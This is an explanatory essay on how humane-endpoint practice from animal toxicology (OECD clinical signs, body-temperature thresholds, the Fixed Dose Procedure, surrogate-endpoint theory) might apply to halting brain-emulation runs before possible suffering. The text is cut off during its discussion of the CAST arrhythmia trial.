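# Early signs for halting brain emulation experiments before suffering appears

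## What a humane endpoint is, and why it might apply to an emulated brain

A humane endpoint is the earliest sign of severe pain, severe distress, suffering or impending death in an animal experiment. When it appears, the experimenter treats the animal, ends the procedure or kills the animal painlessly. The purpose is to spare the animal the worst stage of an experiment whose outcome is already fairly clear. Neuroscientists now build computer models of animal brains that copy real wiring cell by cell. If such a model could suffer, the people running it would need an equivalent rule for when to stop.

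In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory runs an emulated mouse brain, connected to a virtual body in a virtual cage, to study how a drug changes sleep. For five hours, the brain's activity stays within the range the team recorded from living mice. In the sixth hour, groups of cells in the hippocampus, a region prone to seizures, begin to fire together, a little more strongly each time. Simulated serotonin falls, but the virtual mouse keeps walking around its cage.

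The experimenter does not know whether the emulation feels anything. She can let the run continue, and the bursts may fade. She can pause it, which stops the computation and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the full state from which she can resume later. Or she can terminate it and lose six hours of computing and perhaps the finding.

### Terms from the animal laboratory

For a long time, toxicologists measured a substance's harm by counting dead animals. Death was the true endpoint, meaning the outcome they cared about. Stopping an experiment when an animal is moribund (dying, or unable to survive even with treatment) spares it only its last hours. To spare it more, researchers need a surrogate endpoint, an earlier, measurable sign that they use in place of the true endpoint because they believe it predicts that outcome.

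An early change qualifies only if it predicts the true endpoint and leaves time to act. As a made-up example, suppose infected mice turn cold on day three and die on day five. The drop in temperature is a precursor, a change that tends to come before the true endpoint, in this case death. It becomes a surrogate endpoint once someone shows that it predicts death, for instance by finding that nine in ten cold mice die and hardly any warm ones do. The two days in between are the lead time, when researchers can still intervene.

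The true endpoint in an emulation is suffering, which nobody can count in software the way toxicologists count deaths. The three signs in the invented case (departure from the activity of living mice, self-amplifying excitation and a disturbed neuromodulator) are therefore only candidate precursors.

In software, lead time also depends on how fast the emulation runs. If the bursts begin eight simulated minutes before a full seizure, and the emulation runs at a tenth of natural speed, the experimenter has eighty minutes to decide. But software brains might one day run a million times faster than biological ones, according to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an article on the work of Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. At that speed the eight minutes shrink to about half a millisecond, and only an automatic rule could halt the emulation in time.

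### Refinement, and an awkward kind of replacement

Humane endpoints belong to the three Rs, a scheme that William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims of software, summarises the three Rs. Replacement means preferring methods that use no animals. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Refinement means easing potential pain, suffering or distress and improving the welfare of the animals used, for example with painkillers and suitable housing. A humane endpoint is a refinement because the experiment still goes ahead with the same number of animals, but each one suffers less.

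In this scheme, emulations are a form of replacement. Sandberg told Ars Technica that one reason for building them is to avoid the ethical problems of experiments on living animals. But Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports his point that accurate virtual animals will probably require a good deal of testing on real ones first.

The more closely an emulated mouse matches a real one, the better it serves as a replacement, and the harder it becomes to explain why refinement should not apply to it as well. The British licensing rules that *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes cover experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods, so they presumably do not cover an emulated mouse.

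### What makes a model an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", which many writers use interchangeably. The distinction follows a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of how it produces them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics as the target, at a chosen level of biological detail.

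Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would instead retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same reasoning applies to pain. A program that squeals when someone pinches its virtual tail may reproduce only the squeal. An emulated mouse would squeal because of the same processes that make real mice squeal, including whichever of them amount to pain, if the emulation is detailed enough to capture them.

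How much must a model contain to count? On the website that accompanies the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues list what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- It covers approximately all the neurons. "Whole brain" on the website means at least 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume, though the full report sets the bar at 90% of neurons.
- An accurate connectome, meaning a wiring diagram down to the single synapse, constrains it.
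- It has diverse cell types and uses at least point neurons, which treat each cell as one unit without branches.
- It runs at the timescale of neuronal spiking, which is a matter of milliseconds.

The list does not mention neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and opioid peptides that change how whole circuits respond. This matters for the welfare of an emulated animal because a model could apparently pass as a minimal emulation while lacking much of the chemistry that neuroscientists connect with mood and pain. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that passing does not show that a model is faithful. They treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match a biological reference.

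### What exists in 2026

The fruit fly is the most advanced case among animals with at all complex behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the brain of an adult female fly, working from a connectome of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron obeys a textbook rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane and τ the time that the voltage takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the researchers could not measure these parameters cell by cell, so they gave every neuron the same ones. The connections are also simple. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault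 explains in a September 2026 essay, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, that the modellers counted the synapses from one neuron to another, gave the count a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition, and multiplied it by a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error.

When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in this crude model, activity spread over several synapses to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then used light to activate the neurons the model had picked out, this time in living flies, and some predictions held while others failed. Because a single constant sets the strength of every synapse in the model, a surge of activity that looks like a sign of trouble may show only that someone chose the constant badly.

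In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), its technical account, is much more modest. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a small number of output neurons send commands to the body, whose movement changes what the senses receive. The fly steers towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

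Eon Systems itself lists several limits. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Activity in the visual system is somewhat "decorative" for now because it barely affects behaviour. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate brain emulations, replied with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It objects that the walking and grooming are routines in the body model, and that the connectome only switches them on. It argues that a random signal fed into the same body could also produce behavior that looks like a fly's. Validation would require comparing the emulation's internal activity with that of living flies.

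The objection is a good one, and it also has a consequence for humane endpoints, which the Foundation does not mention. A veterinarian judges a mouse largely by its posture, gait and grooming. A virtual body that corrects the brain's errors removes this evidence. In the invented case above, the experimenter could learn very little from seeing the mouse keep walking around its cage.

The gap is far wider for mammals. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of the mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, SciTechDaily reported. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, roughly seven times as many as the model. There is also no full mouse connectome to constrain the model. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre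 out of more than 400. By the minimal criteria, the model is a large, detailed simulation rather than an emulation. It is still relevant because its builders want to use it to recreate epilepsy and follow how seizures spread. Those experiments would study runaway excitation, so a rule that halted every run at the first sign of it would make the research impossible.

In a more recent project, in October 2026, the San Francisco company Exin had an AI agent inject a gene therapy into the brain of a living mouse. The team then connected the mouse to Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, for three nights. *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the procedure. The AI received the mouse's brain and muscle signals, movement data and video, chose images and sounds to present, predicted the response, and corrected its model against what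 the mouse did. There were 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The company calls the result a digital twin, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it predicts responses without reproducing the circuits behind them. It also comes from one animal and has not been peer reviewed. As a safeguard for the living mouse, the AI was not free to show it the rapid flashes that tend to provoke convulsions.

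On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections, and it includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Within days, programmers were using models based on it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Whenever the game character in Doom took a hit, the program sent a signal to two dopamine-linked cells as a simplified punishment, according to *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This disturbed people, and some onlookers began to talk of torture.

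### Could any of these models suffer?

Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator told the public that the fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In others, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome produces the behavior. The connectome itself lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Al Bayan compares it to a metro map, which shows lines and stations but not who is on the train.

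*The Mousing Problem*, a preprint from March 2026, takes nearly the opposite position. It describes the Eon demonstration as the first time a complete connectome has run in a computer and driven a simulated body, considers this a threshold in the ethics of digital minds, and argues that digital suffering is now something to measure. The premise is weak, given Eon's own list of missing parts and the Carboncopies point about the body. Mineault is very probably right about present models. But his technical reasons explain why these programs are not flies, and each becomes weaker as modellers fill in what is missing.

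Discussions of more complete models usually start from a principle of analogy that Sandberg (2014) proposed for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the consideration due to a mouse, and an emulated worm would get the very limited consideration that laboratories now give worms.

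Following the principle does not require believing that software feels. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he expects no agreement or easy proof on that question, so he recommends caution, such as using virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. But pain may not be the only way for an animal to suffer, as Ars Technica notes. A mouse without pain signals could presumably still be afraid.

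Sandberg allows for exceptions where there is "countervailing evidence", but his examples are a problem for the idea of early signs. Two of the three signs that might serve as alarms are, on his account, also evidence that there is no one to harm. He told Ars Technica that if the electrical activity did not look like the real animal's, the model would not be close at all. The counterpart of an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there is probably no consciousness, he said, though it would be closer to something worrisome.

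Both readings can be correct at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the bursts begin the experimenter sees a 20% chance that the emulated mouse has experiences and, if it does, a 5% chance that it is suffering. The overall risk of suffering is then 1%. After the bursts, she lowers the first figure to 10%, because the model now looks less like a mouse, and raises the second to 40%. The risk rises to 4%, even though she is less confident that the mouse has experiences. Had she lowered the first figure to 1% instead, the risk would have fallen to 0.4%. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on how far the model has departed from the animal and in what way, so an alarm that detects only that something is abnormal can't show which has happened.

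There is also reason to expect that the first emulations that might be conscious will be damaged. Sandberg suggested that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, that the first conscious machines could suffer from all kinds of deficits and would have no representative on any ethics committee. The incompleteness of today's fly emulation is a good reason to think it feels nothing, but that argument would be much weaker for a future mouse emulation that was nine-tenths right.

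### Why write a rule before anyone needs it

One reason to choose warning signs before the scan is practical. A team records brain activity while the animal is alive. After death, it slices the brain to map the wiring, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. The team can't go back for anything it didn't record from that animal. The problem is worst for neuromodulators, since recordings of them are still sparse in every species. A laboratory that decides after the scan to add an alarm for abnormal dopamine will have to use data from other animals to define normal.

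An experimenter six hours into a run is also badly placed to choose a threshold, because the computing is already paid for and the result is perhaps an hour away. Teams can practise on present models. If the fly model almost certainly feels nothing, a team can provoke seizures in it, test its own alarms and count the false ones without harming anyone.

The opposing argument is that rules based on today's crude models may fit later ones poorly, and that a published threshold could give people unwarranted reassurance about runs that stay below it. This seems right about thresholds but less persuasive about recordings, logs and checkpoints, which cost relatively little and remain useful whatever thresholds prove right. Preparing also doesn't require believing that emulations are conscious. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) describes how scientists have tended to assume that animals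 lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise, and how some now propose reversing that assumption. Whichever assumption it adopts, a laboratory can decide in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

Someone may already have published a humane-endpoint protocol for emulations, but the obvious sources do not contain one. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately exclude ethical questions from their survey. Eon Systems is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which might help to define when a run has departed from its original, but its announcement does not mention when to stop a run. Sandberg's 2014 call for modellers to "safeguard against software suffering", quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), does not specify what form the safeguard should take. For now, a stopping rule for an emulated mouse has to draw on computational neuroscience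 and on the practice of animal laboratories, where researchers have been able to examine bodies and count deaths.

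## How animal testing replaced death with earlier signs

Under international guidelines for testing chemicals on animals in the 1990s, laboratories were to kill any animal that was dying, or obviously in pain and in severe, lasting distress. In 1994 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that publishes those guidelines, formed a working group to write clearer criteria for recognising such animals. This led to the *Guidance Document on the Recognition, Assessment, and Use of Clinical Signs* (2000). The OECD (2018) still referred to it in a guideline on long-term toxicity studies.

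### Three stages before death

The experts behind Guidance Document 19 divided the approach of death into three stages:

- **Predictable death.** The animal shows signs that it will die before the planned end of the experiment. For example, it can no longer reach food or water.
- **Impending death.** The staff expect the animal to die or become moribund before their next planned check. In rodents the signs can include convulsions, tremor and recumbency (lying down and not getting up).
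- **Moribund.** The animal is past saving.

The middle stage, impending death, depends on when the laboratory next checks the animal as well as on the animal's condition. A rat that will probably die in six hours counts as facing impending death if the next check is tomorrow morning, but not if it is in an hour. A computer could check an emulation continuously, but somebody would still have to decide what the readings meant.

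*Contactless body temperature assessment for signalling humane endpoints in a mouse model*, a study of mice with sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), argues that laboratories often take a humane endpoint to mean killing the animal at this last stage. This preserves tissue samples, which decay after death, but spares the animal little suffering.

In paragraph 10 of its guidance, the OECD gives the ultimate purpose as predicting severe pain, severe distress, suffering or impending death before the animal experiences it. The OECD acknowledges there that toxicologists could not yet make such predictions accurately. But staff could recognise pain, distress or suffering very soon after it began by examining animals carefully against well-defined criteria.

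In 2000, a humane endpoint usually shortened suffering rather than preventing it. Halting an emulation before any suffering appears is a harder goal, and the experts did not think animal laboratories had reached it, even with living animals to examine.

### Choosing the signs and watching for them

The OECD asks laboratories to identify the earliest usable endpoints before any animal becomes moribund. Laboratories that already know of relevant endpoints should write them into the protocol when planning the experiment. To find endpoints, they start with existing data on the substance or similar chemicals from animal studies, cell tests and molecular modelling.

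That often isn't enough. Many laboratories already run a small range-finding study to choose doses, and the guidance recommends using the same animals to learn which signs come first. A laboratory should run a separate pilot study only if nobody has the necessary information, and it should use as few animals as possible. A pilot may make a few animals suffer to spare a larger number later.

During the experiment, staff work from a checklist of signs. To reduce errors, each sign should be one that an observer can mark as present or absent, such as "hunched posture" rather than "looks unwell". The list also needs space for unexpected signs. In a short-term poisoning study, staff check every animal at least once in the first half hour after dosing and periodically over the first day, especially in the first four hours. After that, they check at least daily, and more often and in more detail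 once an animal shows something abnormal.

Most signs are a reason to examine an animal for others but do not justify killing it on their own. In combination, they may indicate severe pain or distress. Staff also record how long each sign lasts, and the experts suggest that all the signs and their durations, added together, could represent the total pain and distress the animal has endured.

Weight loss is one of the few signs for which the guidance gives numbers, and the experts consider it among the most sensitive. Staff should be concerned when an animal weighs over 20% less than control animals, or has lost more than 25% of its weight over a week or longer. The comparison with controls is important for young animals because a sick one may grow more slowly than the others without losing weight. An animal with a large tumour may gain weight while its muscles waste away, so staff also feel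 its spine and pelvis. An emulation would be compared with reference animals instead of a control group. Its measurements could also have a normal total that hides two abnormal parts, as when a tumour's weight offsets muscle loss.

The advice for seizures is to kill an animal if a seizure lasts more than a minute and recurs unprovoked more than five times a day, especially if the test substance is the cause. If researchers induced the seizures and need more time, the experiment can continue, but staff should move the animals somewhere quiet and handle them as little as possible.

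Staff can respond to early signs without killing the animal. They can give a painkiller if it does not interfere with the study. In a study with repeated doses, they can pause dosing or lower the dose. If they keep a deteriorating animal in the experiment, they should weigh what they could still learn against its condition, and watch it more closely. If a laboratory has a scientific reason not to treat or kill the animal, it must write a plan that states when it will check the animal again and what would make it act at that point. Pausing an emulation or lowering a simulated dose would roughly correspond to these responses.

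### Convulsions and tremor in 3,942 rats

How well do such signs predict death? Guidance Document 19 includes a table of data from the validation studies of another toxicity test, which used 3,942 rats. For each sign, it gives the number of rats that showed it and the number that died or became moribund. These are some of the OECD figures:

| Last signs recorded | Rats with the sign | Dead or moribund | Share |
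| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clonic convulsions (rhythmic jerking) | 218 | 207 | 95% |
| Tonic convulsions (sustained stiffening) | 96 | 79 | 82% |
| Vocalisation | 97 | 79 | 81% |
| Lying on one side | 223 | 177 | 79% |
| Tremor | 389 | 296 | 76% |
| Gasping | 143 | 108 | 76% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms followed by the true endpoint, here death or a moribund state. A technician who predicts this endpoint from a rat's clonic convulsions will be right about 19 times in 20, compared with about three times in four for tremor.

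A sign can have a high positive predictive value and still be absent in most of the animals that die. The share of dying animals that show a sign is its sensitivity, which can't be calculated here because the table doesn't give the total number of rats that died or became moribund. That total was at least 296, because 296 of those rats had tremor. Clonic convulsions occurred in 207 of them, so their sensitivity was at most 70%. If the total were 1,000, for example, it would be only 21%.

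The table also doesn't include any times, so a convulsion ten seconds before death counts the same as one ten hours before. According to its footnotes, the signs are the last ones that staff noted before they found a rat dead or killed it, so many of them probably left little time to act.

The figures are also partly circular, because staff killed some of these rats after judging them moribund, and a convulsing rat is likely to look moribund. As an invented example, suppose that 100 rats convulse. Sixty die on their own, ten recover, and staff kill the other thirty because of the convulsions. The table would show 90%, but if half of those thirty would have recovered, only 75 of the 100 would have died on their own. The true size of the effect is unknown.

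The 76% for tremor could instead be too low. If a sign counted towards the deaths only when it was the last one recorded, a rat that trembled at noon, lay on its side at two and died at three would be counted among the trembling rats but not among the trembling rats that died.

An emulation team could easily use the same circular reasoning. If it stops every run in which bursts of activity appear, and then records each stopped run as one that was about to go wrong, its alarm will seem perfect.

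### Falling body temperature

A laboratory can reduce this problem by having one group measure the sign and another decide which animals are dying. Soothill, Morton and Ahmad (1992), in *The HID50 (hypothermia-inducing dose 50)*, did this with 40 mice in a study of bacterial infection. At the time, researchers measured how dangerous a bacterium was by its LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. For four days, one team measured the mice's colon temperature. The other team examined the mice and killed those it considered terminally ill.

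Every mouse that the second team judged to be terminally ill had already become colder. The researchers proposed replacing the LD50 with the dose that makes half of the animals hypothermic, which they considered an earlier, more objective and more reproducible endpoint. The experiment's design makes it less likely that a low temperature reading led the team to kill a mouse. But the finding does not rule out that other mice cooled and then recovered. The experiment also still relied on an observer's judgement that a mouse was dying, rather than on its death. The OECD cited this experiment and one on influenza in mice when it advised that a 10% drop in body temperature may predict impending death. For a mouse at 37 °C, that means falling to about 33 °C.

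In *Surface hypothermia predicts murine mortality in the intragastric Vibrio vulnificus infection model*, Gavin and Satchell (2017) let the disease run its course so they could compare temperature with actual deaths. *Vibrio vulnificus* is a bacterium that people can catch from raw shellfish. Their laboratory had noticed that mice that looked moribund did not reliably die, so the usual endpoint was a poor one. They infected 40 mice with four strains of differing virulence and gave ten others a harmless liquid. They then measured the surface temperature of each mouse's belly with an infrared thermometer every two hours for the first day and twice on the second.

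Nineteen of the infected mice died. Looking back over the readings, the researchers found that a surface temperature of 23.5 °C separated most of the mice that died from most of those that survived:

| Lowest surface temperature | Died | Survived | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.5 °C or below | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Above 23.5 °C | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 40 |

The usual measures of a warning sign can be calculated from this table. Sensitivity is 13 out of 19, or 68%. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that the sign does not flag, is 20 out of 21, or 95%. Positive predictive value is 13 out of 14, or 93%. The researchers also measured lead time. Mice that died after reaching the threshold did so an average of ten hours later, with a standard deviation of five hours. Killing them at the threshold would have spared them a total of 135 hours of infection.

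These results are good for such a simple measurement, but they probably overstate the threshold's accuracy somewhat. Gavin and Satchell chose the threshold after they knew which mice had died, and tested it on the same mice. With only 21 survivors, the true rate of false alarms could be several times the 5% they observed. Their thermometer was accurate to within one degree, so the 23.5 °C threshold is less precise than it looks.

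Two details in the readings would matter to anyone designing an alarm. The anaesthetic cooled 46 of the 50 mice during the first four hours, including uninfected ones, so the researchers looked for the lowest temperature only from the sixth hour onwards. An emulation might need a similar allowance at the start of a run, while its simulated voltages settle from their starting values. Many of the mice that were going to die also warmed up again between the twelfth and eighteenth hours, and were dead by the twenty-fourth. Someone who took a single reading in that period might have thought they were recovering.

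Other laboratories use other thresholds. Mai, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Body temperature and mouse scoring systems as surrogate markers of death*, caused sepsis in mice by tying off and puncturing part of the gut. They found that an internal temperature below 30 °C marked the mice that reached the end of the experiment early. In *Lethal versus surviving sepsis phenotypes displayed a partly differential regional expression*, which used the same operation, the researchers killed mice below 28 °C or above a certain score for visible illness. Gavin and Satchell's threshold is lower still, partly because they measured the skin. They caution that temperature limits depend heavily on the disease and the experiment. A laboratory that adopts temperature measurement therefore has to find its own threshold.

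Even a reliable sign can appear at very different times before death. *The Cynomolgus Macaque Natural History Model of Pneumonic Tularemia* describes monkeys with a bacterial lung infection. The researchers defined hypothermia only after the studies had ended and did not use low temperature as a reason to kill any of the monkeys, so the sign could not affect the deaths it was supposed to predict through their decisions. Of 57 monkeys, 33 became hypothermic. Five did so only around the time of death, 26 lived for another 3 to 57 hours without regaining their normal temperature, and two showed some warming. An alarm based on hypothermia would have come too late for five monkeys and more than two days before death for some others.

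### Stopping before the next dose

All of these signs predict what will happen to the animal that shows them. The Fixed Dose Procedure, an OECD test of how poisonous a substance is when swallowed, uses the signs in one group of rats to predict what a higher dose would do to another group. The OECD adopted it in 1992 and revised it in 2001, according to BfR's *Alternative OECD Test Guidelines* (2021), a list from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment.

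The OECD's *Test No. 420*, which sets out the procedure, instructs laboratories to use only moderately toxic doses in the main study and to avoid any they expect to be lethal. The doses are fixed at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A preliminary "sighting" study helps laboratories choose a first dose that should produce some signs of poisoning without severe effects.

Suppose a laboratory starts by giving five rats 300 milligrams per kilogram. If two or more die, the next group gets 50. If all five stay well, the next group gets 2,000. But if at least one rat shows "evident toxicity" and no more than one dies, the laboratory can stop and classify the substance without giving any rat the next higher dose. Evident toxicity means clear signs that the next higher dose would cause severe poisoning or death in most animals.

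This method comes closer than the others to the goal in paragraph 10, because the sign appears in mildly poisoned rats and the severe suffering it predicts never happens. An emulation team could use the same design, although this is an inference from the animal procedure and no source proposes it. The team would increase the dose of a simulated drug or the strength of a simulated stimulus in steps, using a fresh copy of the emulation for each step. A warning sign at one step would be a reason not to run the next.

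Deciding what counts as evident toxicity is difficult. Sewell, Andrew and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance to support the use of evident toxicity in acute oral toxicity*, report that the subjectivity of this judgement may have kept laboratories from using the procedure more widely. Laboratories can still use two other methods whose endpoint is death, which is easier to identify objectively.

To make the judgement more objective, Sewell and colleagues collected old records on 250 substances from 11 organisations. They looked for pairs of studies in which no rat died at the lower dose and at least one died at a dose six or more times higher. They found 120 such pairs, covering 68 substances and 802 rats. They counted the higher dose as toxic if more than two rats died or had to be killed, then checked which signs at the lower dose had predicted this.

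Several signs, including ataxia (unsteady movement), laboured breathing and increased salivation, had a positive predictive value of 100%. Ataxia was the best supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 100%. The figure for increased salivation rests on very few cases, so its interval runs from 5% to 100%. Lethargy had a positive predictive value of 87%.

All of these signs were rare. Ataxia appeared at the lower dose in only 9% of the cases in which the higher dose was toxic, laboured breathing in 4% and increased salivation in 1%. Lethargy, the most sensitive of the signs that Sewell and colleagues singled out as highly predictive, appeared in 13%. A laboratory that sees a rat stagger therefore has good reason to stop, but it learns very little about whether the next dose is safe if no rat staggers.

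The predictive values also make the signs look more informative than they are. Judging from the rates for lethargy, about three-quarters of the higher doses in the data were toxic. Predicting toxicity every time would therefore have been right in about 75% of cases, so the 87% for lethargy is only a modest improvement. The starting rate is high partly because the researchers kept only pairs in which at least one rat had died at the higher dose.

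The published details are inconsistent. *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity*, a statisticians' summary of the same project, has 80 substances instead of 68 and puts lethargy above 90%. The project was meant to remove subjectivity, but Sewell and colleagues say in one place that the signs should appear in more than one animal and in another that one animal is enough.

Good data do not guarantee quick acceptance. The OECD adopted a similar procedure for inhaled substances in October 2017. Vicky Robinson, the chief executive of the NC3Rs, the British centre for the three Rs, said the route to acceptance was difficult, even when her organisation thought its data were watertight. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) does not list the oral test among the changes, but it covers only methods that use no animals, so the OECD may have revised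 that test separately.

### A pain scale that predicted death poorly

A mouse in pain narrows its eyes, and its nose, cheeks, ears and whiskers change position. The Mouse Grimace Scale turns these changes into a score. It seems an obvious candidate for a humane endpoint, since it is meant to measure pain directly.

Mai and colleagues compared it with body temperature and two general illness scores in their sepsis experiment. They operated on 58 mice, giving 18 sham surgery, 23 moderate sepsis and 17 severe sepsis. Two observers who did not know which operation each mouse had received scored every mouse every four hours for a day. Canadian rules did not allow death as an endpoint, so the researchers killed any mouse that could no longer walk.

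Mai and colleagues summarised each measure by its area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mouse that reached the endpoint has a worse score than a randomly chosen mouse that did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. The better of the two illness scores, the Murine Sepsis Score, reached 0.95 and body temperature 0.88, but the grimace scale reached only 0.78. They concluded that the grimace scale could track how the disease progressed but was not sensitive and specific enough to predict death.

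The ranking is somewhat uncertain. The confidence intervals for temperature and the grimace scale overlap. The Murine Sepsis Score also had an advantage, because it includes whether a mouse moves when prodded and the endpoint was being unable to walk. The score therefore partly measured the outcome it was used to predict. The researchers used the last value recorded for each mouse, which was no more than four hours old, so the comparison provides little evidence about early warning.

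Still, the grimace scale may have measured pain quite well. All of the mice received a strong painkiller, buprenorphine, every four hours. A mouse whose pain was under control could have had a relaxed face while dying of infection, and another could have survived despite great pain. If so, a laboratory that chose signs by how well they predict death would discard a measure of pain in favour of body temperature.

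### What death made possible

Each of these studies depended on an outcome that observers could recognise, and death is the clearest case. Two laboratories will agree on whether a mouse is dead, and roughly when it died, whatever they think about its experiences. Gavin and Satchell could therefore record whether each mouse lived or died and count how often temperature readings had predicted the outcome correctly. But to test the new endpoint this way, researchers had to leave some animals without its protection, and nineteen mice died in that experiment. Sewell and colleagues avoided further deaths by using old records, but the rats in those records had died too.

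The link between convulsions and death comes from counting, but nobody has established a link to suffering that way, even in animals. The OECD experts instead presumed that persistent pain or distress makes an animal suffer unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that whatever is known to cause suffering in humans also does so in animals. They assumed that an unconscious animal feels no pain, and advised waiting to see whether it recovers. These are sensible presumptions about a rat, whose nervous system has much in common with a human one.

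Part of the animal method would carry over to an emulation. A team can define, detect and time a full seizure in a simulated hippocampus, much as a toxicologist records a death. Practice runs on present models could therefore produce a table like the one for the infected mice, with the sensitivity, specificity and lead time of the small synchronised bursts that may precede a seizure. But the table would only show how well the bursts predict seizures, and the team would still need some other reason to think that an emulated mouse suffers during one.

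## Validating an early sign when the suffering cannot be observed

An emulation team can't check a warning sign against suffering the way researchers checked body temperature against deaths. And if the team halts every run at the first warning sign, it never learns what would have happened next. Medical researchers face milder forms of both problems and have worked out in some detail when an early measurement can replace a later outcome.

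### What counts as a surrogate in medicine

A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years before enough of them have died for researchers to compare the groups. Researchers would prefer to judge the drug by something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict rule for when they may use such a measurement as a surrogate. A test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint, which in this case is death.

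He expressed this through the hazard rate, λ, which is the rate at which the true endpoint is occurring at time t among patients who have not yet reached it. Let x be the treatment that a patient receives, and S the patient's surrogate measurements up to time t. The conditions, slightly simplified, are:

- Capture: λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S). Patients with the same surrogate measurements run the same risk, whichever treatment they receive. The treatment therefore has no effect on the true endpoint that the surrogate misses.
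- Prognosis: λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate measurements carry some information about the risk.
- No cancelling: E[λ(t; S) | x] ≠ E[λ(t; S)], where E is the average over patients. When a treatment changes the surrogate, the average risk has to change too. The treatment must not raise the risk for some patients by exactly as much as it lowers it for others.

A correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint satisfies only the prognosis condition. Capture is much harder, as Prentice shows with breast-cancer screening. Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. For this substitute to work, women without the diagnosis must have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. But women with the diagnosis must have the same risk whether or not they were screened,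 so the definition also has to leave out tumours that screening catches early enough to cure.

A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates, and later writers have mostly agreed. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

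### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can happen when a surrogate predicts an outcome but doesn't capture a treatment's effect on it. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths.

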